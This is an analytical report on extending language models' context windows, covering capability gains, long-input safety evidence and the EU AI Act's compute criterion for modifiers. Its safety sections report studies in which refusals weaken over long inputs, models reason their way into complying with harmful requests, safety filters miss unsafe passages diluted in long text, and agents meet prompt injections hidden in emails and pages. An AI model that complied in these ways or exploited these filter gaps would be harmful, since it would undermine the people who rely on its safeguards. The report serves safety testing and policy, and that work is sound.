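Fu and colleagues suspect that pretraining on short texts already teaches a model most of what it needs for long-context ability, so a small amount of further training would only have to unlock it. They see a different view behind Meta's 400-billion-token extension of Llama 2, that developers have to add the ability through large-scale training.

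The best evidence that extension unlocks an existing skill comes from changes too small to teach a model much. AdaRoPE trained at most 50,000 extra parameters and left the original weights frozen, but roughly quadrupled Llama-3-8B's RULER score at 64K. So few parameters probably removed an obstacle to using a skill the model already had, rather than adding a new skill for reading long texts. DroPE also increased the length of text a model could handle without training it on any long texts.

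Wu and colleagues attribute the obstacle to the angles in RoPE. As texts get longer, these angles can reverse which of two tokens gets more attention, even though neither token has changed, which mostly harms reasoning tasks. They can also make neighbouring positions nearly indistinguishable, which mostly harms retrieval. Adjusting the fast pairs improved some scores considerably without training, so the weights already contained ability that the original settings obscured. But the two problems call for opposite adjustments. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between tokens can't avoid both problems beyond a certain length. If that limit matters in practice, it restricts how much ability can be recovered by changing the settings.

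The evidence for a new ability comes from harder tasks. If extension only removed an obstacle, scores should rise quickly and then level off. Llama 2 7B's needle scores roughly fit that pattern, with most of the gain coming from the first half-billion tokens. But ProLong's scores on several kinds of long task kept rising through most of its 40 billion tokens. In Gao and colleagues' controlled comparison, training on longer sequences also improved passage ranking more than training on the same number of tokens at the old length. The model seems to have learned something from the long sequences themselves.

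OlmPool doesn't fit either account neatly. Much of the difference between architectures was settled before extension, which supports the unlocking account. But this difference didn't show up before extension on the tests that Bertsch and colleagues ran, and all three models given a longer extension kept improving. Perhaps pretraining and architecture determine how readily a model can learn to use long texts, and the learning itself happens during extension. This would explain why a billion tokens can be plenty for one model and 50 billion too few for another.

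Extension seems mostly to unlock the base model's existing ability to find information in a long text, while the ability to rank and combine many pieces of information seems to be at least partly learned during extension. There is less evidence for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

If extension unlocks an existing ability, there is a good case for treating the base and extended models as one model with a higher limit. The developer should then have expected the ability from the start, which matters for safety testing. If extension teaches a new skill, the extended weights contain something the base weights lacked, and the case for calling it a new model is stronger. If the base model was merely ready to learn, the developer can't settle the question from its test scores and has to extend it and measure the result.

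### What users gain in practice

A longer window lets a user put more solved examples in the prompt to teach the model a task. At 80 tokens per example, the base model in the invented case has room for about 100 examples and the extended model for about 1,600. The model won't necessarily learn more from the extra examples. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, almost all of the improvement on such tasks came from further training itself rather than from longer training sequences.

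Pham and colleagues provide two direct measurements for code. In the first, the model is given 320 shuffled records of earlier Python computations and has to find the eight that answer a chain of queries, where each result determines what to look for next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right in 94% of cases by reading the whole text. In the second, the model is given 200 programs, many of them deliberately misleading near-copies, and has to find the five pairs that do the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of cases. The 200 programs fill about 100,000 tokens, so an 8,192-token window could hold only about a twelfth of them at once.

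Some models could fit the benchmark's text in their windows but still did poorly on its tasks. Averaged over all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% by reading the text directly, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 10% and Qwen3.8-27B scored zero. The grading is strict, since one missing item makes the whole answer wrong, but Qwen gained essentially nothing on these tasks from having the text in its window.

AI agents fill their windows with a record of their own actions, which suggests that a longer effective length should help them work longer. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 provide a rough natural experiment. The newer model's recall at a million tokens fell by more than half, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. Its scores on two benchmarks of extended research fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp and from 91.3 to 89.1 on DeepSearchQA. So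 recall over very long texts may matter for research agents and much less for programming agents. Anthropic surely changed many other things between the versions, so this is only suggestive.

A programming agent rarely has to hold a whole codebase in its context window, because it can usually open the files it needs one at a time. Subquadratic's own results are consistent with this. On DeepSWE, a test of software work by agents, its model with a 4-million-token window scores 66.4%, while Sonnet 5.5 scores 71.0% with a much smaller window.

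### Losses on short tasks

Extending a model's context window can also make it worse at things its base did well. Position interpolation and an unbalanced mix of training data can both cause this.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the recipe. Fu and colleagues list MMLU scores for four models that different teams had made from Llama 2 7B by extending its window:

| Extended model | Context length | MMLU |
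|---|---|---|
| Together AI's model | 32K | 44.8 |
| Fu and colleagues' model | 80K | 43.3 |
| LongChat | 32K | 42.3 |
| LongLoRA | 100K | 37.9 |

All four started from the same base model, so the spread of nearly 7 points comes from what the teams did to it. Window length alone can't explain the scores, since Fu and colleagues' model beats LongChat with a window more than twice as long. LongChat's training on conversations may also have affected its score, so it is hard to isolate the effect of extension.

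Developers can repair most of this damage, as Meta and Arcee did, but a small change in an average score can hide larger changes in behaviour. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a model that loses one point answers about 140 fewer correctly. It could have got 140 new questions wrong and none newly right, or 1,000 new questions wrong and 860 newly right. The published average would be the same in both cases, although the model's answers would have changed far more in the second.

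### Substitutes for a longer window

A base model can often work with a long text without holding all of it in its window at once. In retrieval, a search program selects relevant passages and puts only those in the window. In summarising, the model condenses the text piece by piece and answers from the summaries. In a long working session, compaction replaces older parts of the record with a summary. If these methods work as well as a longer window, extension adds much less than it seems to.

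Pham and colleagues compared direct reading with four such methods on texts of roughly 100,000 tokens or more. Each method is a harness, a program that manages what the model sees and which tools it can use. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent put the text in files that the model can search with commands. ReAct provides tools for searching by meaning. RLM lets the model write code that splits up the text and calls the model again on the pieces.

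| Model | Average accuracy reading directly | Average accuracy with its best harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% |

Harnesses thus helped most where direct reading worked badly, but they were unreliable, and none beat direct reading on all four tasks. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the 15 memos among 700 that contradicted the others. It succeeded in 44% of cases by reading directly and in all cases with mini-swe-agent, at half the price. On the search for matching programs, OpenCode lowered the model's accuracy from 44% to zero, and RLM lowered it to 2% at ten times the price.

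These results probably overstate what a short-window model could do. All the models in the experiment had long windows, so a harness could still include a lot of text in a single call. Each attempt could also use up to 3 million tokens across all calls. A model limited to 8,192 tokens per call would have to fit its instructions, search results and notes within that limit.

Suppose the base model has to check every clause of the contract in the invented case against every other. It could split the 131,072 tokens into 32 pieces of 4,096 and read them two at a time, which takes 496 prompts and about 11 times as much compute as the extended model needs to read the contract once. If a contradiction only appears when three clauses are read together, the pieces have to be smaller, and checking every group of three takes about 390 times as much compute as that single reading. A better method is to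 list the obligations in each piece and then compare the lists. This would take far less compute, but it fails if the model leaves out a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

Subquadratic makes the same objection to retrieval and summarising in general, arguing that they can discard information before it is clear whether the model will need it. The company sells long context windows, so it has an interest in the argument, but the logic is sound. The objection applies most to questions nobody anticipated when the text was condensed.

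How well a substitute for a longer window works also depends on the model's skill. When Anthropic gave its models a file for notes during a card game, the notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Both models can take in a million tokens, so window size doesn't explain the difference. A weak base model might write poor notes and gain little from them.

Substitutes also complicate the question of whether an extended model is new. Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5% when researchers attached a harness, but hardly anyone would call it a new model, since its weights were the same. Someone who considers an extended model new because it can now handle a 300-page contract has to explain why a similar gain from a harness doesn't count. One possible answer is that the extended ability is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it, whereas a harness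 has to be built and attached separately.

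## How a longer window changes risk and safety testing

A longer window may make harmful tasks that involve a lot of text or many steps feasible. Safe behaviour that the model learned from short examples, such as refusing harmful requests, may weaken when the input is long. The model also takes in more text from strangers, some of whom may have planted instructions in it.

The ideal experiment would run the same safety tests on a base model and its extended version, but no published study seems to have done this. Most researchers instead test one finished model on inputs of different lengths, which shows how length affects behaviour but not how the extension phase changed the weights.

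### Harmful tasks that need a long window

Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. That ability would help with harmful tasks, such as a long fraud, as much as with legitimate ones, such as a long audit. A model with a short window has to compress its record of the work as it goes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures the effect of compression on ordinary decision-making tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled when the full record was in the window, and by about 50% when the record was compressed. At those rates, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at 2 steps would succeed about 61% of the time at 32 steps with the full record and 36% with the compressed one.

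Adding filler to the record lowered success overall but didn't significantly change how steeply it declined. The study concludes that agents fail because of the number of dependent steps, not the length of the text. If so, a longer window won't enable a model that loses track after 30 steps to work unattended for a month. It will only remove the disadvantage of working from a compressed record.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested models directly on harmful tasks. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and asks it to carry out harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless counterparts. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, or up to 800,000 for one model. With 200,000 tokens of random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% on harmless tasks and by about two thirds on harmful ones.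 Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, even though the model has a window of 2 million tokens.

Long inputs thus made these two models worse at harmful tasks as well as other tasks. This is not very reassuring, because the best models in late 2026 use long texts much better than these two did. The tasks also didn't require any of the filler, whereas the concern is about tasks that require the long text. Nobody seems to have measured how a longer window affects performance on such tasks while holding the model fixed.

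### Refusals over long inputs

In the same experiment, adding filler raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths, then much more often near its limit of 128,000 tokens.

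Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that can no longer identify its task may well decline it, and a test that only counts refusals would count those refusals as an improvement.

Long contexts weaken refusals less when the harmful request is stated openly. As a control condition, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) placed 100 openly harmful requests in texts of different lengths. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no surrounding text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Nine models stayed at 98% or higher at the longest length, and more than half of the total decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. The grading was lenient because a response counted as a failure only if it carried out the request in full. The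 test was also an easier case than deliberate attacks, in which people have used long prompts to weaken models' safeguards.

*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found little consistent effect of length between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Its test has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts, in which the text or the question contains something harmful or misleading. Llama-3.1-8B chose the safe answer 43% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 49% at both 64,000 and 128,000. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 50% or 51%. But the texts average only 42,000 tokens, and raising the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 doesn't affect a text that already fits. The low scores are more worrying than the trend. At 32,000 tokens, none of the six small models in the main comparison chose the safe answer much more than half the time.

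A model does harm only if it both agrees to a harmful task and can finish it. Grok 4 Fast agreed more often as the text grew, but could finish hardly any of the tasks. An extension phase is meant to restore the ability to use long texts. If it does so without also restoring refusals, the extended model is more dangerous at long lengths than a model that accepts long input but can't use it well.

### Rules and facts in a long session

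As a conversation gets longer, models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated debugging job with eight standing rules, three requiring the model to include something and five requiring it to leave something out. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 still gave the required incident number in every response, but 63% of those responses broke a rule against bullet points. An operator who checked only for the required items would miss these violations. Bullet points do no harm, but the same failure would matter for a prohibition such as "never send customer data outside the company".

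Models also behave less safely later in a conversation, although length may not be the main reason. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), safety fell from nearly complete at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of depth. After 30 to 40 levels, the simulated user's messages became safer again but the model's did not, which suggests that earlier text was still affecting it. According to the study, this doesn't show that accumulated text is the only cause.

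Longer documents also lead to more invented answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of the questions are about things the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers to 3.4% of these at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 41.7% to 53.9%. The choice of model mattered more than the length, since GLM at 128,000 tokens still made up far fewer answers than Llama at 32,000.

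A shorter window may be worse than this fading. A base model with an 8,192-token window would eventually lose the opening rules altogether, unless the surrounding program repeated them. A model that follows a rule in 37% of its responses is unreliable, but it does better than one whose input doesn't include the rule.

Developers can also enforce a rule outside the text the model reads. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot-arm system that stores an obstacle's position separately from the conversation and checks each route before the arm moves, so the conversation's length doesn't affect the check.

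### Safety filters

Many companies use a separate model as a filter to flag unsafe prompts and answers. Extending the main model's context window doesn't change the filter, but the filter now has to process much longer texts.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filters, counting strict and lenient settings separately, on short unsafe passages placed in harmless Wikipedia text. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the filters caught 76% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%. The longest texts are about 44,000 tokens, a third of the extended window in the invented case.

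Most of the loss came from dilution. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. A filter can avoid much of the dilution by reading a text in pieces, which raised the average of six filters by 22% across five benchmarks without any training.

The decline starts at lengths that a base model already handles, so context extension doesn't cause all of it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested versions of LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral on texts of only 600 to 6,000 tokens, and found that these general-purpose models also miss more harmful sentences as a text grows.

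A long window can also help with oversight, since a reviewer checking an agent's final report against what it did hours earlier needs to see both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar check, in which Claude Mythos 5 compared a draft safety assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate but pointed out gaps in the draft's list of blind spots. It could delegate parts of the review to other agents, so it's unclear how much its window contributed.

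### More text from strangers

An agent's window fills with emails, web pages and program output, and an attacker may have hidden instructions in any of them. This is called prompt injection. The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds there, because some may be a legitimate part of the task. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message telling the agent to enter a code from its inbox.

Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction. The chance that a full window includes one is 0.2% for the hypothetical base model's 20 pages and about 3% for 330 pages. A base model that reads the same 330 pages in pieces is still exposed to the same hostile page. The main difference is that the extended model keeps that page in its context for longer, alongside any private files it opens later.

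There is little evidence on whether models are more vulnerable to prompt injections in long texts. *MINE* (2026) describes a suitable test, with 694 texts in matched short and long versions. But the long versions average only 4,032 words, or about 5,400 tokens, so they would fit in the base model's window and can't measure the effect of extending it. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests eight models on long inputs. When the task was reviewing academic papers, simple injections worked every time on at least one model, compared with a 3% rate of the attacker's goal occurring without an injection. A model that already fails every time can't do worse on longer texts, so this result doesn't help isolate the effect of length.

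### Which test results still apply after extension

How much of the base model's safety evidence still applies depends partly on how the developer extended it.

| Evidence about the base model | Does it apply to the extended model? |
|---|---|
| Short-text results, if the developer used only dynamic rescaling | Yes, for any text that fits in the old window |
| Short-text results, if the developer used fixed rescaling without training | Probably, but a quick retest is sensible |
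| Short-text results, if there was an extension phase | Only as a prediction, because the weights have changed |
| Dangerous knowledge that the base model showed on short questions | Very likely |
| Failure at dangerous tasks that need a long text | No |
| Detection rates of a text filter | Only at the lengths tested |
| Checks that don't read the conversation | Yes |

Evidence that the base model has a dangerous capability applies to the extended model more reliably than evidence that it lacks one. If the base model can explain something dangerous in one page, training it on another 10 billion tokens of books and code is unlikely to remove that knowledge. But when the base model failed a task because the material didn't fit in its window, that failure is no evidence that the extended model would fail too.

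Further training can damage safe behaviour even on short prompts. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that this can happen even when the new data is harmless. In its tests on maths, sentiment classification and code, methods designed to prevent forgetting preserved safe behaviour. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), the damage is greater when the new data resembles the data used for safety training. This is mildly encouraging for extension on books and code repositories, which don't resemble conversations about harmful requests.

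Newer extension recipes may be riskier because their training data includes long written-out reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares training on maths problems with long reasoning and on the same problems with only the solutions. Training on the reasoning made all three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the solutions did much less damage. In a case study, the model reasoned its way into complying in 67% of responses after training on reasoning, compared with 31% after training on solutions and 6% before either kind of training. The researchers suspect that the model learned to work around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. Since both sets contained the same problems, a developer who describes the extension data only as "mathematics" doesn't disclose whether it includes the long reasoning that increases the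 risk.

Most developers extend the window before safety training, so they can repair any damage from the extension and test the finished model. Extending a model that has already had safety training is riskier.

Safety training on short texts helps with long ones, but not fully. Huang and colleagues trained two models on ordinary long-text data mixed with different kinds of safety data:

| Safety data in the mix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
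|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF, an existing set of short conversations | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| Their own questions and answers, without the long texts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Their own questions and answers, with the long texts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The scores are percentages of safe answers on Huang and colleagues' long-text test. The short version of their safety data produced more than 60% of the gain in both models, so the data's subject seems to have mattered more than its length. Huang and colleagues are still right to conclude that short safety data can't replace long safety data. Half of the test's tasks also appear in the training data, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

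### What a test at full length costs

System cards don't always show which context lengths the tests covered. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 divides its harmful-request tests into single requests and conversations, but gives no lengths in tokens. The model responded safely to 94.7% of harmful single requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and to 99.5% in the chat application. In conversations, reviewers found that it sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. Anthropic also ran about 4,100 automated audit sessions on the model and lists very long sessions among the audit's blind spots. These results don't show whether the 94.7% rate would hold for a request at the end of a 900,000-token file.

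Long tests are expensive at public prices. *Behold Mythos!* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, so testing it once on each of 100 requests, each placed in a million-token text, would cost about $1,000. Repeating the test at half that length, a quarter and so on would add less than another $1,000.

Conversations cost far more if the model has to reread everything at each turn. Filling a million-token window in 100 equal turns means processing about 50.5 million tokens, which costs $505 at $10 per million. At that rate, 4,100 such audit sessions would cost about $2 million, although reusing the KV cache avoids most of the repeated work.

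The developer's costs are lower. In the invented case, reading 10,000 safety prompts that fill the 131,072-token window takes about 4% as much compute as the extension phase. A developer with enough compute for the extension therefore has enough to test the result at full length, at least for single requests. Independent researchers pay the public price. Hadeliya and colleagues tested only four models because of their budget, and they limited GPT-5's harmless tasks to 10,000 tokens of filler, a fortieth of its window, partly because of cost.

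## Testing for a new model by compute share and by measured behaviour

When a company extends the context window of a model that someone else developed, EU law may make that company responsible for the extended model. The company may have to document its changes and, if the base model is powerful enough, assess the extended model for systemic risk. The European Commission decides whether the company is responsible mainly by how much compute the modification took. A study for the Commission's research centre proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour changed.

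### The Commission's test for downstream modifiers

The AI Act mentions that developers can modify a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes intended to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

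The one-third criterion, which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, is only an indication that the change is significant. The Commission expects a model changed by that much training to differ enough that regulators and client companies need new documentation. It also expects the training to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For models with systemic risk, it says the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk. The Commission gives no calculation to justify choosing a third rather than, say, a tenth.

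The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Ignoring attention, training an 80-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about ten times as many FLOP as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same number. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size, which the Commission wants to avoid. It argues that a lower threshold for small models won't discourage people from modifying them, since modifying them also takes less compute.

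A modifier may not know the original model's training compute and may be unable to estimate it. In that case a fixed number replaces the relative one:

| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Model with systemic risk | a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The lower of the two starting figures is the amount of compute above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and the higher is the amount above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The lower figure was still in force in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

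For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. It must document the modification, publish a summary of the data used for it and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

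### The criterion applied to real extensions

The hypothetical extension takes 0.19% of the base model's training compute, far below the one-third criterion. The developer would have to do about 180 times as much further training to reach it. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the extension takes about 850 H100 chip-hours, and reaching the criterion would take about 150,000.

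The table compares this with the largest published extensions and with two that outsiders carried out on Meta's models.

| Extension | Whose model | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, to 131,072 tokens | Either | 0.19% |
| Nvidia's recipe, Llama-3.1-8B to 4 million | Another developer's | about 0.4% |
| ProLong, Llama-3-8B to 512K | Another developer's | about 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B to 128K | The developer's own | 5% to 8.2% |
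| DeepSeek-V3.1, at 32K and 128K | The developer's own | up to about 30% |
| Llama 2 7B to 32K | The developer's own | 20% to 39% |

The figures for Nvidia and ProLong were calculated with the formula that includes the attention term, assuming that attention covers each full sequence. DeepSeek's figure is a rough upper estimate for V3.1. It takes the 4.5% of pretraining chip-hours that V3's extension used and scales it up, because V3.1's extension used nearly seven times as many tokens. The true share is lower if V3.1 did a greater proportion of this training at the shorter length than V3 did. The range for Llama 2 comes from different ways of counting attention.

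All the large shares come from developers extending their own models, which the criterion doesn't cover. The two outside extensions fall short of the criterion by factors of about 80 and 24. This fits the Commission's expectation that few modifications meet it today. The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", and a full-attention extension to a million tokens could reach the one-third threshold with budgets that large developers already use.

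Not knowing the original compute does not raise a modifier's limit. A general-purpose model without systemic risk normally takes at least 10^23 FLOP to train, so the ordinary limit is normally no lower than the fallback, a third of 10^23. In the invented case, the fallback would lower the limit from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 220 billion. The fallback does not raise the limit for models with systemic risk either. If an outsider had carried out Meta's 800-billion-token extension of Llama 3.1 405B entirely at full length, the extension would have used about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the fallback. Because Meta has published the model's training compute, the limit would instead be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

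The test in the April 2025 consultation draft may have been much stricter than the one the Commission adopted. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes the draft threshold as a fixed 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes it as a third of the original model's compute, which is the threshold the Commission adopted. The difference is large for context extension. ProLong took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times the fixed threshold, and the invented extension would have reached half of it.

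### Large changes from small runs

Compute share is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Hacker and Holweg point to research in which a little fine-tuning made a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and to attacks that do a lot of damage with a little poisoned data. They conclude that neither the size of the dataset nor the number of changed parameters can show that a modification is minor.

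Context extension shows the problem clearly, because a little training can restore an ability that the old window blocked. After half a billion tokens of training, Fu and colleagues' Llama 2 model, whose base had a 4K window, found a hidden sentence in 81% of cases at lengths up to 128K. Including attention, that training took about 0.06% of the pretraining compute, less than 1/500 of what the criterion requires. Ten billion more tokens would hardly have improved the score.

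A company could also meet the criterion without making the window longer. DeepSeek-V3.1's second extension phase was far larger than V3's but had the same target length. If another company had done that work with a little more compute, it might have become a provider. Treating it as one wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because the new data would probably still have changed the model. But no one could tell from the compute figure alone what had changed.

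Elsewhere in its guidelines, the European Commission treats context length as relevant to capabilities. If a provider argues that its model isn't among the most advanced despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, the Commission strongly advises the provider to describe the model's expected context length, along with its size, architecture and tool use. It would be odd to consider context length there but ignore a sixteenfold increase when asking whether a modification changed the model's capabilities.

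A better defence of the criterion is that the original provider can easily foresee that someone will extend an open model, because the recipes are public and take little compute. If the provider extends the model itself and tests it in advance, the modifier has less need to repeat the work. But the provider can't foresee how well the model will handle longer texts after someone else extends it. OlmPool showed that similar models can respond very differently to the same extension, and an outsider may also choose data that the provider didn't expect.

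### Repeated extensions

Suppose a company extends the context window of another developer's model in four steps, from 8K to 64K, 128K, 512K and a million tokens, and each step uses 10% of the original training compute. No step reaches the one-third threshold, but together they use 40%. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Commission doesn't say whether to add the steps up. It advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act makes providers responsible for a model over its whole life and counts training compute cumulatively.

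Adding up the steps is surely the better reading when one company does all the work, since it could otherwise avoid the criterion by splitting one extension phase into several. The right reading is less clear when four companies each carry out one step. None of them has changed the model much, and holding the last one responsible for all 40% would be harsh. It is also unclear which model the later companies should treat as the original. If each company uses the version it received, the denominator grows with every step, which makes the criterion slightly harder to meet.

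Under the consultation draft, according to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if its work first pushed the combined compute above 10^25 FLOP. For example, if a base model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier used 2.5 × 10^24 to extend its context window, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, but the extension's compute would be only 31% of the base model's. The draft rule would have applied to this modifier, whereas the final criterion doesn't. Hacker and Holweg supported the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the stricter duties by splitting development between them.

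### Extensions without training

Rescaling alone involves no training, so its compute share is zero. The criterion therefore can't distinguish a twofold extension from a 32-fold one, or either from no change.

Hacker and Holweg mention other modifications with the same property: retrieval systems, filters and system prompts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a company lowers the score applicants need to be shortlisted. This can change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

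The legal test behind the compute threshold could still cover rescaling, since it depends on whether capabilities changed significantly, not on how the modifier changed them. Someone who quadruples a model's usable window with one edit has arguably changed its capabilities. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the compute criterion as the whole test, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that read only this page would reasonably conclude that rescaling can never make it a provider.

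### The case for a simple number

The main argument for the compute criterion is that companies can apply it. Many people modify open models, and most of them have no legal department or evaluation team, but they usually know roughly how many tokens they trained on and how many chips they used. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the related threshold for general-purpose models a fairly straightforward criterion. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

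The criterion also keeps the burden on developers low. According to the Commission's FAQ, the high threshold is meant to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. This argument is stronger for models with systemic risk, where provider status requires extensive safety work, than for ordinary ones. A lower threshold for ordinary models would add little work, because a company that extended the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model would only have to describe the extension and its data, much of which it would want to record anyway.

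*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that compute tracks the cost of training, so regulators can spare small companies and concentrate on well-funded ones. A relative threshold loses some of this advantage. A company that modifies a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can become a provider after about 19,000 hours on H100 chips, while a much richer company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B can use more than 7 million hours before the criterion applies.

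Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the Commission's one-third compute criterion and adding consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded a third or if the review found major new risks. They would generally clear a system that retrieves documents from an ordinary company archive, but not one that draws on the files of a nuclear oversight agency. The Commission's criterion alone is simple, but it misses dangerous modifications that take little compute. A purely risk-based approach would treat every fine-tuning as potentially substantial until tests showed otherwise, which they think would overburden small companies.

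This would be an improvement for context extension, but their examples mostly concern risky data. An extension phase that used books and code would look harmless under such a review, because the danger lies in the tasks that the short window used to prevent, not in the data. A reviewer would have to ask which harmful tasks need more text than the base model could take in, and there is little evidence on this yet. Companies would also lose some certainty, since two careful reviewers could disagree about what counts as a major risk.

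The rules are already somewhat uncertain. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission assesses significant change case by case and says little about what "significant change" means. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Enforcement is also very recent. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

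The fallback for models with systemic risk could also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing its compute thresholds a priority for 2026. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback would also rise tenfold.

#### Who is responsible below a third

If an extension stays below the criterion, it isn't clear who has to update the model's documentation. Orrick reads the Commission's silence as leaving the original provider responsible, even for work it didn't do. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. A company that licenses its model can demand this information by contract. A company that releases open weights has more difficulty doing so, because it could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models if its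 licence has too many restrictions.

The modified model's name may also matter. Orrick suggests that a company could become the provider by marketing a modified model under its own name or trademark, however small the change. Hacker and Holweg argue for the same result by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems. People who extend open models often give them new names, such as ProLong. If this view is right, the name could matter more than billions of tokens of training. But the view is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant.

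### Measuring the change in capabilities

A more direct test would compare the two models' behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, sets out how to do this. The Joint Research Centre says its group of outside experts, who produced this study and five others, informed the guidelines. The study doesn't represent the position of the Commission, which chose a compute criterion instead.

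Pacchiardi and colleagues first consider borrowing the AI Act's rule for changes to high-risk systems. A high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, is assessed for a stated purpose. A later change counts as a substantial modification if the assessment didn't anticipate it and the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. This rule doesn't work well for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. CERRE also says it doesn't work well for general-purpose systems, which usually have no initial assessment to compare with. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use the original model as the baseline.

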